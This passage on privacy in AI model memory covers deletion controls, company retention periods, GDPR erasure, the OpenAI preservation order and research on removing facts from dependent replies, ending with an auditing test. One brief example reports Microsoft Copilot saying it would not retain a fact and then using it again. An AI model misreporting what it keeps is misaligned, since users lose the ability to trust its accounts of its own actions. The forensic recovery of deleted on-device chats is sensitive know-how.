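The strongest objection to relying on these controls is that most people won't use them. In the FENCE study, few people found the ordinary memory settings without help. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 American chatbot users, recruited largely through social media and acquaintances, and found that frequent users were more likely to manage their privacy settings. Occasional users, who may have forgotten what they said months ago, are the least likely to check. Privacy International's *Guides to LLMs* help people find such settings, but the campaign group objects to placing the burden of privacy on users alone and wants stronger protection by default.

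A rough calculation supports the objection. Let E be the number of sensitive facts a system would wrongly save, f the share a filter stops, u the share of the remaining facts that belong to users who check their memory, and c the share of those that the users find and remove. The number left is

E × (1 − f) × (1 − u × c)

Suppose E is 1,000, u is 10 percent and c is 50 percent. With no filter, inspection removes 50 facts and leaves 950. A filter that catches 82 percent, as FENCE's local model did with sensitive messages, leaves 180, and inspection then removes nine more. The values of u and c are invented, but even users who checked more carefully could not correct facts that the page leaves out. In the test by Jarin and colleagues, someone who read every line of ChatGPT's memory page would have seen 33 of the 67 details it had stored.

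So inspection can't replace a restrictive default, but it lets users catch errors of fact. A filter may correctly let through "works in Leeds" without detecting that the user moved to York last month. Access rights can also benefit people who never use them. Zannettou's study of real memories was possible because 80 people requested their data from OpenAI.

A company can make inspection easier by telling users what is kept without waiting for them to look. Jarin and colleagues suggest a short notice when an assistant saves something, stating the kind of information, its purpose and how long the company expects to keep it. They also suggest a password or PIN for the most sensitive entries, since anyone who picks up an unlocked phone could otherwise read them on a complete memory page. The review dates suggested earlier for lasting preferences would help too, since a user is more likely to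 answer one question about her diet than to read forty entries in a settings menu.

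## Deleting information so that it stays deleted

A user can delete an unwanted memory, but the same fact may still be stored elsewhere. Suppose she told an assistant that she had a job interview in York. The assistant saved "interviewing in York", added a line about her career plans to her profile, and helped her write a cover letter that is now in her file library. It also mentioned the interview in later replies about trains and clothes. The invitation is in her connected email, and the assistant provider's logs contain the saved memory. If she deletes only the saved memory, the other copies remain, and a background process may find the interview in the old chat and save it again.

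Asking the assistant to forget can be even less reliable. Xie, Wang and colleagues gave 135 such requests to six memory systems built for developers, using up to three language models (*Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, 2026). A system passed a request only if it stopped revealing the fact, even under trick questions, kept unrelated facts, and could still learn similar new ones. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent). The standard was strict, since one wrong answer was enough to fail a request, but many systems failed because the request never changed what they had stored. The simplest system saved the request like any other message, so "forget my interview in York" would have become a new record of the interview.

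### Four meanings of "forget"

A button marked "forget" could do any of four things.

| Act | What it changes | What remains | Nearest control in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop mentioning | The assistant brings the fact up less often | Every copy, and the fact may still influence answers | "Don't mention this again" |
| Stop using | The application no longer gives the fact to the model | Every copy | Turning memory off |
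| Delete the memory | The saved entry disappears | The chats, files and emails behind it | Deleting a saved memory |
| Delete every source | The user removes each copy she can reach | Logs and backups, until they expire | No single control |

Developers blur the difference between deleting a record and making it harder to find. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that most systems "forget" by giving old or little-used records less weight in searches, so the right question can still retrieve them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, describes a system that keeps every outdated version for auditing but leaves it out of normal searches.

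Someone who is tired of hearing about an ex may want the assistant to stop mentioning him but keep the chats. The interface should show what each button does and which copies of the information it leaves behind. For example, turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves past chats in place, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

### What the companies delete, and when

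To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first shared the fact. OpenAI also tells her to check the memory summary, her other chats, her library files and her connected apps.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, but may keep it longer for security or legal reasons. The deadline also does not apply if OpenAI has de-identified the chat and separated it from her account, but a de-identified chat can still identify her.

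The same 30-day period applies to what ChatGPT has learned from past chats once a user turns off "Reference chat history", and to the logs of deleted memories. Each action starts its own period, so if a user deletes a memory today and the chat it came from three weeks later, the last copy may survive for more than seven weeks.

A file saved to a user's ChatGPT library stays there after the user deletes the chat that used it. OpenAI keeps a file in a project until someone deletes the file or the project, and a file uploaded to a custom version of ChatGPT until someone deletes that version.

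OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that disconnecting an app stops future access but leaves the chats that used its data. Deleting one of those chats also removes the app data kept in it, but archiving the chat deletes nothing. Even after a chat is deleted, an email it used is still in the user's inbox, so ChatGPT can read it again if the app is still connected.

Google's general retention policy for all its services allows about two months to delete data completely and up to six months to remove it from encrypted backups. The longest exception is for human-reviewed Gemini chats, which Google can keep for up to three years.

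After changes in August 2025, Anthropic's consumer policy gave the company 30 days to remove a deleted chat from its systems. Anthropic could keep undeleted chats for up to five years if the user allowed training. It could keep chats for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them as breaking its rules. Someone comparing the three companies by their "30 days" or "two months" would therefore miss the longer periods in the exceptions.

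### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a company to erase personal data "without undue delay" in several situations. The main ones for assistant memory are when the data are no longer needed for their purpose, when the user has withdrawn her consent and the company has no other legal basis, when she has objected and the company has no overriding reason to continue, and when the company processed the data unlawfully. The EU Court of Justice held in 2024 (C-46/23) that a data protection authority can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested erasure.

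The user in the York example can therefore ask the company to delete her profile, chats, embeddings and logs as well as the one saved memory. The deadline is the same as for an access request. The company must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the deletion, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The right has exceptions. A company may keep data as far as it needs it for:

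- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task
- public health
- archiving, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work
- legal claims

An exception that lets a company keep data for one purpose doesn't let it use the data for others. If a company has to keep the chat about York for a lawsuit, it still has to stop using the chat to personalize answers. Deleting data from backups is difficult in practice because a company often can't remove one person's data without rebuilding the whole backup. Britain's data protection authority accepts a delay in deleting backup data if the company doesn't use the data in the meantime and overwrites it on a set schedule.

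### The chats OpenAI had to keep

A court order can override a company's promise to delete data within 30 days, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the newspaper and other publishers argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered deleted and temporary chats on the free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not the Enterprise or education plans. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order in June.

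The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats, and Wang approved their agreement in October. The duty ended on 26 September 2025, except for certain accounts the publishers had identified. OpenAI returned to its 30-day deletion schedule but still had to keep the chats it had already preserved. Someone who deleted a chat that June therefore could not assume it was gone by the end of the year.

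The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify. To keep a European user's data under such an order, OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims. A designer can't prevent these orders but can limit how much data they cover by saving less. For example, a company that never saved "interviewing in York" has one less copy to keep.

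### Facts that survive in later replies

Even a company that deletes promptly may miss copies that the assistant wrote itself. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrated this on three commercial assistants in August 2026. Ohrimenko, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. She also removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories, and Copilot said it would not retain the fact, but used it again because it was still in the chat.

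In the more surprising Gemini example, a user said she lived in Paris, asked about swimming and museums, and then deleted every message that named the city. Later she asked Gemini for a job application paragraph that stated her preferred city. Gemini wrote "Paris", which it could work out from its earlier replies about the Seine and the Louvre. Each example is a single demonstration, so they don't show how often this happens. Ohrimenko reported them to the companies, which acknowledged her reports.

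Her solution starts with a definition. If the model had a message in view when it wrote a reply, that reply depends on the message. Anything the model later wrote with that reply in view depends on the message too, and so on down the chain. In symbols, the set to delete for a message m is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m₁) ∪ Dep(m₂) ∪ …

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the replies that the model wrote with m in view.

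For example, the assistant might write four replies after the user's remark about her interview. The table leaves out the question that prompted each reply.

| Reply | Earlier text in view | Does it depend on the remark? |
|---|---|---|
| A: wishes her luck | The remark | Yes |
| B: suggests what to wear | The remark | Yes |
| C: explains how long to boil an egg | None | No |
| D: turns the clothing advice into a shopping list | Reply B | Yes, through B |

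Deleting the remark means deleting A, B and D as well. D is a list headed "interview shoes", which reveals the remark even though the remark was not in the model's input when it wrote D. Reply C can stay. If the application had sent the whole chat to the model each time, C would also have to be deleted, even though it is about an egg.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore limits what the model receives. It stores every message separately and retrieves those most similar to the new question, up to five, leaving out any below a minimum similarity. DeLLM records which messages the model received for each reply. When the user wants something deleted, it finds the matching messages and uses these records to remove them and everything that depends on them.

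She tested it with 100 invented people, each with ten facts, and asked each system to delete one fact per person. The table gives the share of questions that two small OpenAI models answered correctly afterwards.

| System | Deleted facts | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, with an instruction to delete | 96% and 98.5% | 99.7% and 100% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% and 2.5% | 100% and 100% |
| No memory at all | 1% and 1.7% | Not tested |

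DeLLM retained almost no memory of the deleted facts and lost none of the others. On a second test, with longer facts about invented authors, one model's accuracy on deleted facts rose from 89 to 95 percent with ordinary memory. Ohrimenko suggests that this happened because the deletion requests repeated the facts.

DeLLM is slightly less accurate on questions about a past conversation. It answered 79 and 69 percent correctly, compared with 84 and 76 percent when the models received the whole conversation. Its search retrieves five messages and sometimes misses the right one. On the longer facts about authors, DeLLM did better than ordinary memory, probably because the models had less irrelevant text to read.

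DeLLM has gaps that a designer would have to fill. It tracks what the model wrote but not links between the user's own messages, so "What should I wear to meet the panel?" could remain as a clue to what was deleted. The tests also specified what to delete, but real users are often vague about it. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system plans to remove and asking them to confirm. Her definition also allows a company to mark messages as unavailable instead of erasing them, which keeps them out of answers but would not satisfy Article 17.

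### How many innocent replies go too

Strict deletion removes any text that might contain the deleted fact, including text that does not. It therefore removes a summary of forty messages if the user deletes any one of them, even if the summary mentions only three. The more messages a memory is based on, the more likely it is to be removed. If the user deletes a random 1 percent of her messages, a memory based on four messages has a 3.9 percent chance of being removed, and one based on 100 has a 63 percent chance.

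*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measured this effect with Linera, a system that encrypts every stored text and calculates the key to each summary from the keys to everything in the model's context when it wrote the summary. Destroying the key to one message makes every text that depends on it unreadable, even in a forgotten backup. The researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, deleted them, and tested how many a thief with all the files and current keys could recover. The thief recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had its own independent key, and none with Linera.

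The share of memories lost to deletion depended on how the model wrote them. Deleting a random 1 percent of messages destroyed 73 percent of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, but only 3.8 percent when it wrote from four messages at a time. Real deletions probably destroy fewer memories than random ones, because people tend to delete neighboring messages about the same thing.

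A company could try to avoid deleting unrelated memories by guessing which messages influenced each one. Ameur and colleagues linked each memory only to the three most similar texts. This saved many memories, but with whole-session summaries it left the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets readable.

Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages works better than strict deletion alone. In a smaller test with another model, a score for answer quality fell from 28.5 to 16.1 after strict deletion of 1 percent of messages, then recovered to 26.9 after rewriting. But the company can rewrite a summary only if it still has the other messages, which gives it a reason to keep old chats longer. Storing short memories, each based on a few messages, avoids most of this conflict. It also makes tracking copies more important, because the model repeated secrets word for word more often when it wrote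 from short excerpts.

### Clues and traces

Some facts can survive even when a system removes every dependent reply. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed 456 secrets that a reader could also work out from other messages. In one case, a company has hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. A reader could infer this from a contract that names the firm, a filing that names its owner, and notes about a dinner that name her husband, though none of these messages states it.

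The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, along with everything derived from that message. The assistants still answered questions about the secret correctly in 17 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the system. When the same models received the surviving clues directly, they worked out 85 to 99 percent of the secrets. So when an assistant fails to reveal a secret, its search may only have missed the clues. Deleting ten more messages, which a model picked from twenty candidates, still left 39 to 76 percent of the secrets recoverable.

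Every secret in this test had about eight supporting messages by design, so most real facts should be easier to remove. Deleting the dinner notes automatically would also be wrong, since the user may want them. The assistant could show her the related messages it finds and let her choose which to delete.

Storage software also leaves traces of deleted data. Deleted rows can remain in unused parts of a database file until new data overwrites them, and some search indexes mark an embedding as deleted without removing it. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory system, copies a memory's text into a history table when it deletes the memory. Amazon's retention of Alexa transcripts was a similar failure on a much larger scale.

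Deleted conversations can be recovered even when an assistant keeps everything on the user's phone. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied ten Android apps that run a language model on the phone (*Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*). In each of 60 sessions, they held a conversation, deleted it and copied the phone's working memory. They always recovered all the text that the model could still use before the deletion, along with an average of 38 percent of the older text that it could no longer use. With the recovered data, they could restart the conversation and question the model about it.

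This attack needs access to the phone's working memory while the app is still running. The police might have that access after seizing a phone, but an ordinary thief probably would not. The traces last only until something overwrites them. The result does not apply to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude when they run on company servers. If an assistant runs on the phone itself, the developer should overwrite the conversation in working memory when the user deletes it.

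### Information already used for training

All these methods work on text outside the model. Once a company has trained a model on the chat about York, the model contains no separate entry for the chat that the company could delete. Ohrimenko points out that the sure method is to retrain the model, or the affected part of it, without the chat, which is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters, but researchers have sometimes still extracted the supposedly forgotten data. Deleting a chat before the next training run can keep it out of future models. A company should not promise that its delete button removes information from models it has already trained, and a user worried about this is safer turning training off before she shares the information.

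### A test an auditor can run

An auditor can test deletion from the outside by planting a fact, deleting it and trying to retrieve it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), ran this test with random codes that no model could guess. When they deleted only the original message, they could still recover about 20 percent of the codes from summaries, roughly the same share as when they deleted nothing. Rewriting the summary, deleting it or blacking out the code each reduced that share to zero.

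The auditor can use random codes to detect exact copies but not paraphrases, and so should also plant ordinary facts, such as a fear of flying. But a model may guess these facts correctly without remembering anything. In Ohrimenko's test on invented authors, models with no memory answered about a third of the questions correctly. The auditor therefore needs three sets of test accounts with otherwise identical chats.

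| Accounts | Treatment | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Learn the fact, then delete it | What survives |
| Keep | Learn the fact and keep it | Whether the assistant stored it at all |
| Never told | Never receive the fact | How often it guesses correctly |

The test then has six steps:

1. **Plant the facts.** In the first two sets of accounts, the auditor mentions a code and an ordinary fact, then asks for help that uses them, so that the assistant has a reason to copy them. She waits a few days for background summaries.
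2. **Check that they are there.** She asks about the facts in a new chat. If the assistant never stored a fact, its later silence proves nothing.
3. **Delete them.** She uses one control at a time, such as deleting the saved memory or deleting the chat, and writes down exactly what she did. Testing "delete everything" alone would not show which button fails.
4. **Ask directly.** In new temporary chats that can use existing memories, she asks "What is my locker code?" and "How do I feel about flying?" As in a user's own check, the questions must not contain the answers.
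5. **Ask indirectly.** She asks for a packing list for the pool or the best way to get to Rome. If the assistant suggests the train without being asked, the fear of flying may have survived. She also tries role-play and questions that need several steps, as Xie and colleagues did.
6. **Repeat and compare.** She asks again after a day and after the company's stated deletion period, and puts the same questions to all three sets. She also checks that the assistant still knows facts she did not delete.

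For a random code, one correct answer after the deadline is a failure. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a similar test, counts any exact reconstruction as a disclosure, whatever the guessing rate. For ordinary facts, the auditor can estimate the share that survived deletion as

(d − g) / (k − g)

where d is the share of correct answers in the accounts that deleted the fact, k the share in those that kept it, and g the share in those that never received it. If these are 26, 90 and 10 percent, then 16/80, or 20 percent, survived.

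The auditor needs to test many codes, because even if none of 60 independent codes comes back, the true failure rate could still be almost 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The auditor should also request an export from each account and search it for the codes. A company testing its own product can also search its databases, indexes, logs and backups for copies that the assistant never retrieved.
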